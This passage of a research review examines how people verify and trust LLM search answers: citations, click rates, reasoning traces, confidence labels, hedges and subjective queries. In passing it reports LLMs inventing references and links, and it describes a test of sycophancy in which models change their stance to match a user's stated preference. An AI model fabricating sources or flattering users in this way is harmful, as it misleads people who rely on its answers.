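Academics have more reason to check sources than most people, and more practice. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 of them, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, in hour-long sessions. Participants spent half the session thinking aloud while doing a research task they had already planned to do with an LLM, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, and were then interviewed. Most used ChatGPT, and others used Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity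 or a specialised research assistant. The team did not reveal until the interview that they were studying verification.

Some of the cited sources did not exist or could not be reached. One participant asked ChatGPT three times for literature in a new field and received invented references in correct academic format, along with the same two links repeatedly. Two others followed links to missing or wrong pages. The format reassured some participants, one of whom said, "These references are now coming up and I like the look of that."

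Real sources caused problems too. Titles often sounded relevant because the system had picked up a word from the question, and participants had to open the paper to learn that it didn't support the claim. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". Answers that opened with a paraphrase of the user's request strengthened the illusion, and several participants reread their own prompts looking for an error when the LLM had made the mistake.

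Finding the relevant passage in a source took further work. The LLM only occasionally gave its location, such as a page number for a quotation from an uploaded paper. Otherwise, participants searched the document for the words in the answer, which failed when the LLM had rephrased them. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after removing the word "theory". One answer cited no more than five sources in the text but listed 33 at the end, so it was unclear what the rest had contributed.

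Participants also could not judge from the answer alone whether a source was reputable, so they looked up authors and journals in Google Scholar or other databases. The tools' labels were not always reliable. One tool, a research assistant, wrongly described a paper as a systematic review (a survey of all the studies on a question), and a participant who did not want reviews discarded it.

Because checking takes time, people did it selectively. Six said they would verify information later, when they needed it for a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that they may never do so, and that people tend to keep believing what they first accepted as true. Experts were sometimes better able to notice errors, because a claim conflicted with what they knew. People new to a topic had the most to gain from checking, but some accepted anything that sounded plausible.

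A single correct quotation could also lead a user to stop checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations verified one from a paper, found both halves of it in the same paragraph, and accepted the next two without checking them. If the quotations are equally likely to be wrong and their errors are independent, one correct quotation is weak evidence about the next, because a system that misquotes one time in five would still pass a single check 80% of the time.

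A sample of sixteen is too small to show how common these problems are, and most participants used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also make people more careful. In Kim and colleagues' first study, participants thinking aloud opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

### How often people open citations

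In everyday use, the rate is far lower. Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, and 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the data covered nearly 69,000 searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of the searches with a summary and 15% of those without. They clicked on a source inside the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with one. This is a share of visits, not of users as the article's title suggests, and the share of people who ever clicked on a source may be much higher.

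Newer data come mainly from marketing companies, which measure how often people visit a website after it appears in the search results. In Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, the agency Seer Interactive reports that this click-through rate rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026 for searches with an AI Overview. The rate was about 2.1% for pages the overview cited and 0.9% for uncited pages on the same results page. For searches without an overview, it was about 3.3%. A cited page can also appear in the ordinary list of results, so some of its visitors may not have used the citation.

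Citations may draw visitors to a page, but Google tends to cite pages that match the question well, and these would probably get more clicks anyway. Search Engine Land reports that click-through rates fell by nearly 60% when an overview appeared, based on data that the research company SparkToro collected between January and April 2026.

Experiments can show whether the overviews caused the drop, but comparisons like these cannot, because Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of search than others. Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026) discusses an experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, published in August 2026. According to the study's title, AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving the user's experience. Montti's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (2026) describes what is apparently the same study, which tracked more than 1,000 users,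 and reports that Google's AI Mode sent fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked it.

Surveys give a very different picture. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) cites GWI survey figures in which 50% of daily users of AI Overviews say they click on the sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. People may overstate how often they check, as Ryser and colleagues' participants seem to have done. The figures may also include people who click on sources in only a tiny share of their searches, since someone who opens one source a month can truthfully say that they click on them.

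A low click rate limits how much good citations can do. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were 12.8 percentage points more likely to get the right answer than people who ignored the links. If opening the link caused the whole difference, links prevented about three acceptances for every 100 wrong answers at that experiment's 25% click rate. At a 1% click rate, they would prevent about one for every 800 wrong answers. But any trust that people gain from merely seeing citations affects everyone who reads the answer.

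The real effect could be larger, because people outside experiments may open links mainly when they have doubts or when a mistake would be serious. Many searches are also too trivial to check. Someone who gets a football score from a summary has little reason to open the source. To find out whether people check when it matters, researchers would need click rates for high-stakes searches, such as those about medicines, reported separately for correct and wrong answers.

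## Explanations and statements of confidence

Citations mostly help the few people who open them, whereas an explanation printed with the answer reaches everyone who reads it. The word "explanation" covers four different things, any of which could have come with the typhoon answer:

- An argument gives reasons why the answer is right, for example that warm seas around the Philippines feed storms.
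- Displayed reasoning is text in which the model appears to work its way to the answer, such as "First, consider where the Philippines lies."
- A search account lists what the system did to find its material, such as the queries it ran and the passages it used.
- A statement of confidence tells users how sure the system is, in words, as a percentage or with a colour.

An argument is about typhoons, while the other three are about the system. Users often treat an argument as if it also described how the system reached its answer.

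### Why arguments persuade

An LLM can write an argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. How much a convincing argument should reassure a reader depends on how often wrong answers get one too. Suppose a share p of a system's answers is correct, and readers find the argument convincing for a share s of the correct answers and a share t of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a convincing argument is correct is:

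ps / (ps + (1 − p)t)

If a system's arguments convince readers equally often when its answers are right and when they are wrong, a convincing argument gives readers no evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and its arguments convince readers for 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only 82%. This fits the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, in which explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers.

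An argument may also be unrelated to how the system produced the answer. The model usually writes the argument after the answer is fixed, and a different model could write it just as well.

Displayed reasoning may be weaker evidence than it looks, even though reasoning models generate it before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that models do not always follow their written reasoning, and that sound reasoning and correct answers are only loosely correlated. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning, not the original text.

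### Arguments and reasoning beside wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether these texts help people catch mistakes. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from a hard entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek's R1 model had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of R1's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

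The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions. The first showed only the answer. The second added R1's reasoning trace, the raw text it generated before answering, and the third added a summary of that trace. The fourth added an argument for the answer, and the fifth added arguments for and against it, both written afterwards by a different model. After each problem, participants who saw an explanation also rated whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

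| Version | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers (over-reliance) | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column gives the clearest evidence that people mistake an argument for an account of the AI's process. Participants found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although the model that wrote the argument had no part in producing that answer. They found the actual trace least helpful.

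Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for the answer alone (47.3%), compared with 41.9% with a trace and 43.9% with a one-sided argument. The share of wrong answers that were accepted rose only with the one-sided argument, by about four percentage points. Each version had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points in this share could easily be due to chance, and the largest difference between versions was 11 points.

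They also describe arguments for and against as the only version that made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of this ability is the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which was 6 points for the answer alone, 16 with a one-sided argument, and 21 with either a trace or arguments on both sides. The trace made people accept more correct answers, while the two-sided arguments also made them accept fewer wrong ones.

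Whether traces or two-sided arguments are better depends on how often the system errs. If it is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did in the study, replacing traces with two-sided arguments would lead them to accept about 7 fewer wrong answers and reject about 66 more correct ones per 1,000 answers. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for football scores.

Readers seemed to treat a clear trace as a sign that the answer was correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. A clear trace was therefore little evidence that an answer was correct, though an unclear one was some warning that it was wrong.

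The participants could not look anything up, which isolates the effect of the text but differs from search, where users can. The problems also had long solutions with steps a reader could follow, whereas an argument about typhoons has fewer steps to check.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an LLM's reasoning is wrong or sounds too certain. In their online study, 68 people each entered six factual questions, read the LLM's answers with their rationales (step-by-step reasoning) and decided whether to accept each answer. One group saw the rationale together with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it.

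Each participant saw three correct rationales and three flawed ones. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale placed Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and ended with the conclusion that it is not on the West Coast. The researchers ended some rationales with a confident sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a hesitant one, and the rest with neither.

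| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Accepted the answer | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale shown at once | 3.92 | 89% | 5.66 |
| Rationale shown after a delay | 3.91 | 95% | 5.60 |
| Rationale shown on demand | 4.03 | 88% | 5.59 |
| Correct rationale | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed rationale | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |
| Certain wording | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| No statement of certainty | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
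| Hesitant wording | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

The timing made no significant difference, though with about 23 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one. Correctness and wording both mattered, but the gap between certain and hesitant wording was larger on all three measures than the gap between correct and flawed reasoning. This was so even though the wording was a single sentence that the researchers had added whether or not the reasoning was sound.

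The study did not measure over-reliance on wrong answers. In the Miami example, the answer is correct with either rationale, so a participant who rejected it because of the flawed rationale made a mistake. If the other questions followed this pattern, the drop in acceptance from 94% to 86% was under-reliance. The participants still reacted sensibly, because a contradiction is a reason to doubt the conclusion. Some described being wary when the reasoning seemed inconsistent but the answer seemed right. Sun and colleagues also had no group that saw only answers, so they cannot tell whether showing a rationale raises trust.

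Participants wrote that they used the rationales to check the model's logic, for example to see whether it had overlooked something. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives reason to doubt that people can do this well. In this study, researchers planted errors in a model's displayed reasoning about 400 moral scenarios that combined images and text. People noticed contradictions and invented facts fairly often, but they spotted omissions only 40% of the time. A confident tone made them notice fewer errors without changing how much they agreed with the model or trusted it. Omissions were also the most common errors in the reasoning of the six real models the researchers examined. Displayed reasoning is therefore least useful for catching omissions, the kind of error that caused the poor typhoon answer.

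### Showing how the search was done

A search account should be more useful there, because it describes the steps where retrieval goes wrong. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, studied whether such accounts improve people's mental models, meaning their ideas of how a system works and what it will do. They built four versions of a RAG chatbot on GPT-4:

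1. The first showed only the answer.
2. The next added a list of sources.
3. The next also showed the query that the system had sent to Google, which it had rewritten from the user's question and the conversation so far.
4. The last also showed the line "Is the response in source documents?" with a yes or no, which an automatic check supplied.

Sixteen people who already searched with chatbots used all four in this order. They thought aloud while completing tasks such as identifying a mushroom or replacing an ingredient in a recipe, and the researchers interviewed them before and after.

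Most participants could describe the technology in general terms, as a model trained on a large amount of internet text, but few could explain a particular result. Some contradicted themselves. One first said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, then said that it looks up resources in a database and assembles a response from them.

The extra information improved understanding only for people who already knew a good deal. Participants liked the sources and opened them, but most did not conclude from them that the chatbot had searched the web. Several had come across invented links or tools that attach sources after writing the answer, so they were unsure what the sources had contributed. Their doubt was reasonable, since Ding and colleagues' software also attached citations after writing the answer. Three people who knew more did conclude that the chatbot had searched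 the web, and seeing the query next to the sources helped two of them. The researchers had hoped the rewritten query would show that the chatbot used the earlier conversation, but participants instead copied it into a search engine to check the result themselves.

It is unclear whether trust improved, because Degachi and colleagues did not measure it on a scale. In the interviews, one participant said they would trust the last version more than the first, which was "completely a black box". Another opened a source for the mushroom task, found nothing about mushrooms in it, became sceptical and wanted to check every website. One participant admitted to checking less towards the end. Average satisfaction fell from 5.00 out of 7 with the answer alone to 4.60 with sources and 3.38 with the query, then rose to 4.33 with the yes-or-no line. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so growing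 familiarity or fatigue could have caused part of this change.

The study suggests that an account of the search helps people who know how to use it. The yes-or-no line would not have helped a reader of the typhoon answer, because that answer was in the source documents.

### The cost of showing too much

Earlier work on a system without an LLM shows why more detail can backfire. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up weights for 600 words. One version showed only the overall rating on a gauge. The other also coloured each word as the user typed, by its effect on the rating.

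The 74 participants expected the detailed version to be more accurate than the simpler one before they tried either. After writing about an emotional experience with each, they trusted both equally, and half preferred each version. Thirteen people who chose the simpler version called the coloured words in the detailed one distracting, although scores on a mental workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions.

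Others had noticed errors. One person had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated" and could not overlook that the E-meter had marked it as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge wrongly thought that it considered the whole context of their writing, when both versions used the same word weights. People thus kept a good opinion of the simpler version partly because they could not see its mistakes.

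Detailed explanations also reduced trust when the system was right. In a follow-up with 12 students, several objected that the system treated "I" as slightly negative. They thought the word should be neutral, although research links its frequent use to low mood. Some also expected the overall rating to match the balance of green and red words, and were confused when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones.

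Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, starting with a simple account and letting users ask for more. This reduces clutter, but what the simple account leaves out affects whether users' trust is calibrated. They suggest that early feedback might hide possible errors while users learn how a system works. Someone using a search engine to choose a medicine needs to know about a possible error straight away, and is unlikely to press a button to find one they do not suspect. It would be better for search engines to show at once that a source is missing or doubtful, and leave the full list of queries for those who want it.

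### Colours that mark doubtful figures

A statement of confidence is the shortest of the four kinds of explanation and the easiest to use, if it is accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways researchers estimate an LLM's confidence. They can look at the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, ask the model how sure it is, or compare its answers to the same question over several attempts. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts, and LLMs are often overconfident.

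*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested word probabilities in search. The researchers first measured how much people over-rely on LLM search when they get no warning. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people online to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Participants used either ordinary web search or a GPT-3.5 search tool that gave direct answers without sources.

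For the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (92% with web search and 95% with the LLM), but the LLM group took about half as long. The fifth pair included the Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that pair was 93% with web search and 47% with the LLM.

The 51 people who used the LLM succeeded or failed depending on the answers they got. Thirty asked only one question, and the 23 of them who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong car. Most of those 23 had pasted in the task's question, while most of the seven who got a correct answer had reworded it. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. Even so, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

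In the second experiment, 120 people used an LLM search tool built on GPT-3. Whenever an answer contained a measurement, the software looked up the probability that the model had given to that number. One group saw numbers with a probability above 50% in green and the rest in red. Another saw only the red colouring, and a third saw no colours. On the pair of cars that the LLM got wrong, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

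The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 people with colours asked a useful follow-up question about the difficult pair, compared with 5 of 24 about an easier one. Only 2 of 19 people without colours did so. Average reliability ratings barely changed (4.1 out of 5 without colours, 4.0 with both and 3.8 with red only), so reliance improved greatly with little or no loss of general trust.

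However, the experiment's design made the warnings unusually good. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair. Red therefore appeared mostly where there was an error, and asking again usually produced the right figure. In a RAG system, asking again may repeat the mistake. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong number, such as when it copies last year's figure from an outdated page, and the software would then colour the number green. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting lowered trust, but their study had no task that could show whether it improved participants' decisions.

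### "I'm not sure, but..."

Systems can also express doubt within the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early large experiment in which 404 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. One group saw only plain answers. For the other two, half the answers included a hedge, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") for one group and in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...") for the other.

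| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Willing to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. People may have interpreted the two differently, since those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

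Kim and colleagues also found that hedges changed how much people wanted to use the system but not their beliefs about its ability, benevolence and integrity, so a questionnaire about competence alone would not have detected the effect.

People with no AI did best. When the AI was wrong, they got 64.7% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its unhedged answers. Hedging the answers recovered only part of this loss.

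Later experiments have been less encouraging. In 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 US graduates similar medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, which were again right half the time. One group saw no statement of confidence. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning in a diagram, or red shading on individual words. None of the three displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them.

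Shading individual words to show doubt made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, against 67.4% without shading), perhaps because words without deep shading looked safe. The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but they also used it as a substitute for checking, opening fewer links (an estimated 31.8% of the time, against 55.7%) and running fewer searches. One participant who did not check explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

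For the experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw a confidence level, given as a label (high or low) or a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

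Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5). Their ratings of correct and wrong answers differed by about the same amount (3.77 against 3.62), so they barely recognised the errors without help. Once they were told which answers were correct, the type of label no longer affected their trust. Trust then rose by about half a point for correct answers and fell by 1.4 points for wrong ones.

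Interviews before the experiment help to explain the weak effects. Eight people interpreted a figure such as 85% in several ways, including as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, and how closely it follows its source. Some changed their interpretation during the interview. The difference matters because if each of ten statements in an answer is independently 85% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only 20%. One person thought that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Most interviewees preferred percentages for being exact, but participants in the experiment initially trusted answers with percentages the least.

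### When lower trust is a gain

Warnings usually lower trust, but this is only useful if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many correct ones. Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough calculation. Let g be the rise in participants' accuracy when a hedge accompanies a wrong answer, and c the fall when it accompanies a correct one. If an answer has a chance q of being correct, a hedge does more good than harm when g(1 − q) is greater than cq, which means:

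q < g / (g + c)

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy on wrong answers by 8.4 points, from 43.6% to 52.0%, and lowered it on correct ones by 3.0 points, from 92.2% to 89.2%. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, such a hedge is worth adding when the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being correct. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy on wrong answers by 15.2 points and lowered it on correct ones by 11.7, which puts the limit at about 57% on the same assumption. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the limit for first-person hedges rises to about 93%.

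The figures come from an exploratory analysis and have wide margins of error, but the reasoning applies to any warning. On a system that is right 98% of the time, hedging at random would mostly discourage people from believing correct answers. A useful warning has to appear mainly on answers likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges without regard to correctness, so the gain in accuracy was partly due to the system's poor performance. That poor performance also partly explains why participants were less willing to use the system, which was justified because they did better without it.

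Warren and colleagues' low-confidence labels are an example of discouragement, since they lowered the perceived accuracy of correct and wrong answers alike. The hesitant sentences in Sun and colleagues' study probably were too, if all the answers were correct. Spatharioti and colleagues' red numbers helped because they marked the errors and people could act on them.

Even an accurate warning may only frustrate people if it gives them no practical next step. Participants in Degachi and colleagues' study were disappointed when they asked about a risky topic and the chatbot referred them to an expert instead of answering. One credited it with "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but complained that it had not completed the task. A warning about a mushroom is more useful if it names the features that distinguish edible species from poisonous ones, or links to a guide that does.

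Companies may still prefer warnings that overstate uncertainty to ones that understate it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell further after a confident error than after a hesitant one, and one interviewee said they would probably stop using AI if a confident answer turned out to be wrong. The researchers therefore suggest cautious indicators. But if a system hedges every answer, users cannot tell which ones to check. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers uncritically even though all the major chatbots warn that they can make mistakes.

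The hedges that chatbots produce on their own are also an unreliable guide. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* examined five commercial models and found that their expressions of doubt depended heavily on the subject and the preceding conversation. A user who compares a hedged medical answer with a firm answer about history may therefore learn more about the model's phrasing than about which answer to check. Most of these experiments also changed one signal at a time. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, users see several at once in real conversations, so they may have to weigh a hedge against a citation and a fluent argument for the same answer.

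## Trust in results for abstract or subjective queries

Most experiments so far used questions with a known answer, so researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong one. Many searches, such as those for a nostalgic photograph or the best Marvel film, have no such answer. People still trust the results to some degree, and they can trust them too much or too little.

### Four kinds of query

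A query can leave its right answer open for different reasons:

- An abstract query is for a concept that need not appear in the words or metadata of the items sought, such as "photographs that convey loneliness".
- A subjective query has a right answer that depends on the asker's taste, values or purpose, such as "What is the best Marvel film?"
- A contested query is about a matter on which there is no consensus, such as whether the US government should fund "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.
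- An ambiguous query has wording that fits more than one question. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car.

Ambiguous queries are the easiest to deal with, because the searcher knows what they meant and the system can ask. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) compares search engines to people in different jobs. A "Customer Servant" returns only what fits the query as typed, while a "Librarian" tries to work out what the searcher really wants, for instance by asking a question or looking at what they have read before. The Librarian is plainly better for an ambiguous query such as "jaguar", but inferring what the searcher wants is risky when the query is contested. In one of the paper's examples, a librarian who knows that a reader likes conspiracy theories about moon landings recommends more of them.

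A query can be both abstract and subjective, but abstractness mainly makes matching items hard to find, while subjectivity makes it hard to say whether the system has found them. A query for loneliness is abstract without being very subjective, because most people would agree that a man alone on a station platform at night conveys loneliness better than a wedding party does.

### How vector search handles an abstract query

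Image search by meaning compares vectors, as text search does. The model that produces the vectors, such as CLIP, is trained on photographs and their captions, which mostly name what is in the picture. A photograph of a child's bicycle in a garage is more likely to have the caption "old bike" than "nostalgia", so the training data contains many examples of bicycles and far fewer of nostalgia. A search for "nostalgia" will probably favour whatever people tend to label with the word, such as faded prints and vintage cars.

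*TRACE* (2026) tested retrieval on tangrams, which are silhouettes made from a few geometric pieces. The system had to identify which of 12 silhouettes a person meant by a phrase such as "guy doing a weird dance move". For most descriptions, CLIP gave all 12 nearly the same score, with an average gap of about 0.05. A second method fetched web images matching the description and compared them with the silhouettes. It separated the candidates more clearly, but its errors were also larger. It performed poorly on metaphors and on purely geometric descriptions such as "zig zag with square on top". CLIP learned from photographs, so it would probably do better on ordinary pictures than on silhouettes.

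Narrow gaps between scores matter for trust because users can't see them on the results page. The system shows ten images in order whether the first scored far above the tenth or barely above it, and it shows ten even if the collection contains nothing nostalgic.

Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) found in *Description-Based Text Similarity* that ordinary text embeddings also work poorly when people search for a text by an abstract description of its content. They prompted an LLM for matching and non-matching pairs, and a model trained on these pairs did significantly better. Some of the failure therefore comes from the models' training data rather than from vector search itself.

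*FOTO* (2026), a search tool for figures in astronomy papers, did worst on vague queries. In one benchmark, two embedding models scored about 0.80 out of 1 on detailed queries but only 0.40 and 0.32 on vague ones. But each query had only one target figure, and a vague query may describe several others equally well, so some results counted as wrong may have been good matches.

It is also hard to explain why an image matched. Its score is a sum of hundreds of products, none of which stands for "faded colours" or "childhood". Rotating all the vectors together would change the products but not the scores, so the products cannot serve as a list of reasons. When an image search displays a sentence such as "the empty swing evokes childhood", a language model has most likely written it after the ranking, and it could write a similar argument for nearly any picture. Users can still look at the picture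 and decide whether they agree. SoulSeek's explanations were easier to dispute because they referred to conditions the user had written.

### What calibrated trust can mean without one right answer

Researchers usually evaluate search by asking assessors whether each result is relevant. One common measure, Precision@10, counts the relevant items among the first ten results. According to Coghlan and colleagues, "relevant" generally means that a document is about the same topic as the query. Two careful assessors will mostly agree on which results are relevant to a query about typhoons, but they may disagree about the results for "nostalgic".

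Suppose a system returns ten images for "nostalgic". One user accepts eight and another accepts four, so the system's precision is 80% for one and 40% for the other. The average, 60%, matches neither user's judgment. Even if the first user accepts every image the second does, they disagree about four, so any single answer key would contradict one or the other on at least four images. The system therefore has no single accuracy score for this query, and a trust level of 80% would be right for the first user and far too high for the second.

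Even for abstract or subjective queries, some levels of trust in a result are better than others. That trust has three parts, which users can check separately.

Trust in an answer's factual claims is the easiest kind to check. An answer recommending a film may give its director, running time and age rating. These claims are either right or wrong, so over-reliance and under-reliance have the same meaning as before, and a user can check the claims by opening a source.

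Trust that the items fit the user's own criterion is different, because only the user can judge the fit. Users can judge an image in seconds, so they are unlikely to accept one that doesn't fit, but they can judge a film or a holiday only afterwards. They can check the system by counting how many results fit over several searches. If four images out of ten fit, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%, while 40 out of 100 narrows the range to between 31% and 50%. Users should judge each image before they read the system's explanation, which might persuade them to accept one they would otherwise have passed over. The count doesn't measure whether the system left out better images, but rewording the query, for example as "faded family snapshots", may bring some of them up.

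People with unusual tastes have more reason to doubt an LLM's recommendations. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared the films, books and podcasts that 348 people chose for themselves with those that LLM-based agents chose for them, and found the agents' choices less distinctive and less varied. A user can test for this by describing two very different tastes and seeing how much the suggestions change.

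The last part, which matters most for contested queries, is trust that the answer covers views fairly. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies an answer as one-sided if it doesn't include statements both for and against. This test is weak, since an answer with thirty arguments for and one against would pass. It can also be the wrong test, because giving both sides equal space misleads people when the evidence is lopsided. A more useful check is to ask the opposite question in a new conversation. "Why should the government fund sanctuary cities?" and "Why shouldn't it?" should bring up much the same facts.

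*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test for sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user, in everyday advice. The researchers ask a model whether something is good or bad and note its usual stance. They then ask again, adding that the user prefers the opposite view but giving no new argument. If the model changes sides, they count the answer as sycophantic. The test needs care with matters of taste, where a preference is new information. A system should stop recommending fish restaurants to someone who hates fish, but it would be sycophantic if it also started saying that fish is bad for people.

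### Do explanations help when the question is a matter of opinion?

Łajewska and Balog ran one of the few experiments on trust in RAG answers that included opinion questions. They took 30 queries from a standard collection of search conversations and produced two answers to each. The better answer drew on relevant passages and covered the topic well. The weaker one was either generated by the LLM without any documents or covered only one aspect. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

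Each of the three kinds of explanation was tested on ten queries, and every explanation was truthful. Ten people judged each pair, giving 100 judgements per kind and 300 in all. The last column counts the judgements that switched from the weaker answer to the better one.

| Explanation | With the better answer | With the weaker answer | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | List of supporting passages | Note that the answer had no traceable origin | 23 |
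| Factual grounding | Links from each statement to its passage | Note that nobody could reliably check the claims against sources | 27 |
| Information coverage | Note that the answer covered several aspects | Note naming points it may have missed | 19 |

Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of the 300 cases without explanations and in 165 with them. The switches in the table total 69, so at least 12 of the 81 extra choices came from people who had at first preferred neither answer.

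The improvement is large, but the notes made it fairly easy. Telling people that an answer "has no traceable origin" comes close to telling them to distrust it, and commercial systems don't display such notes. Even so, 45% of the judgements did not favour the better answer. Participants' comments suggest this was because many preferred the weaker answer when it was clearer or gave practical advice, and because specific examples made an answer seem more trustworthy whether or not the examples were accurate.

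Some participants dismissed sources when a question seemed to be a matter of opinion. "Sources are not needed for subjective questions", one wrote, and another didn't care about citations for the same reason. Others found extra coverage distracting, including one whose query was about meat dishes and who saw no use in a broader view. Łajewska and Balog conclude that systems should adapt explanations to the type of question and use sources mainly for factual ones.

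The evidence for that advice is thin. Only 21 crowd workers took part, and the six who completed all five sets of queries supplied 180 of the 300 judgements. Participants also answered 29% of the attention questions wrongly, although the researchers consider the data good. The differences between 27, 23 and 19 switches are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers chose factual queries for explanations of sources and grounding, but complex or controversial ones for coverage, so the study cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the question. The remarks about subjective questions are individual comments, and the researchers did not count how many participants agreed.

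The word "better" is also ambiguous. One of the coverage queries was "What do you think is the best Marvel movie?" A longer list of considerations answers this more fully, but someone who wanted one good suggestion could reasonably trust the shorter answer more.

### Do people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks?

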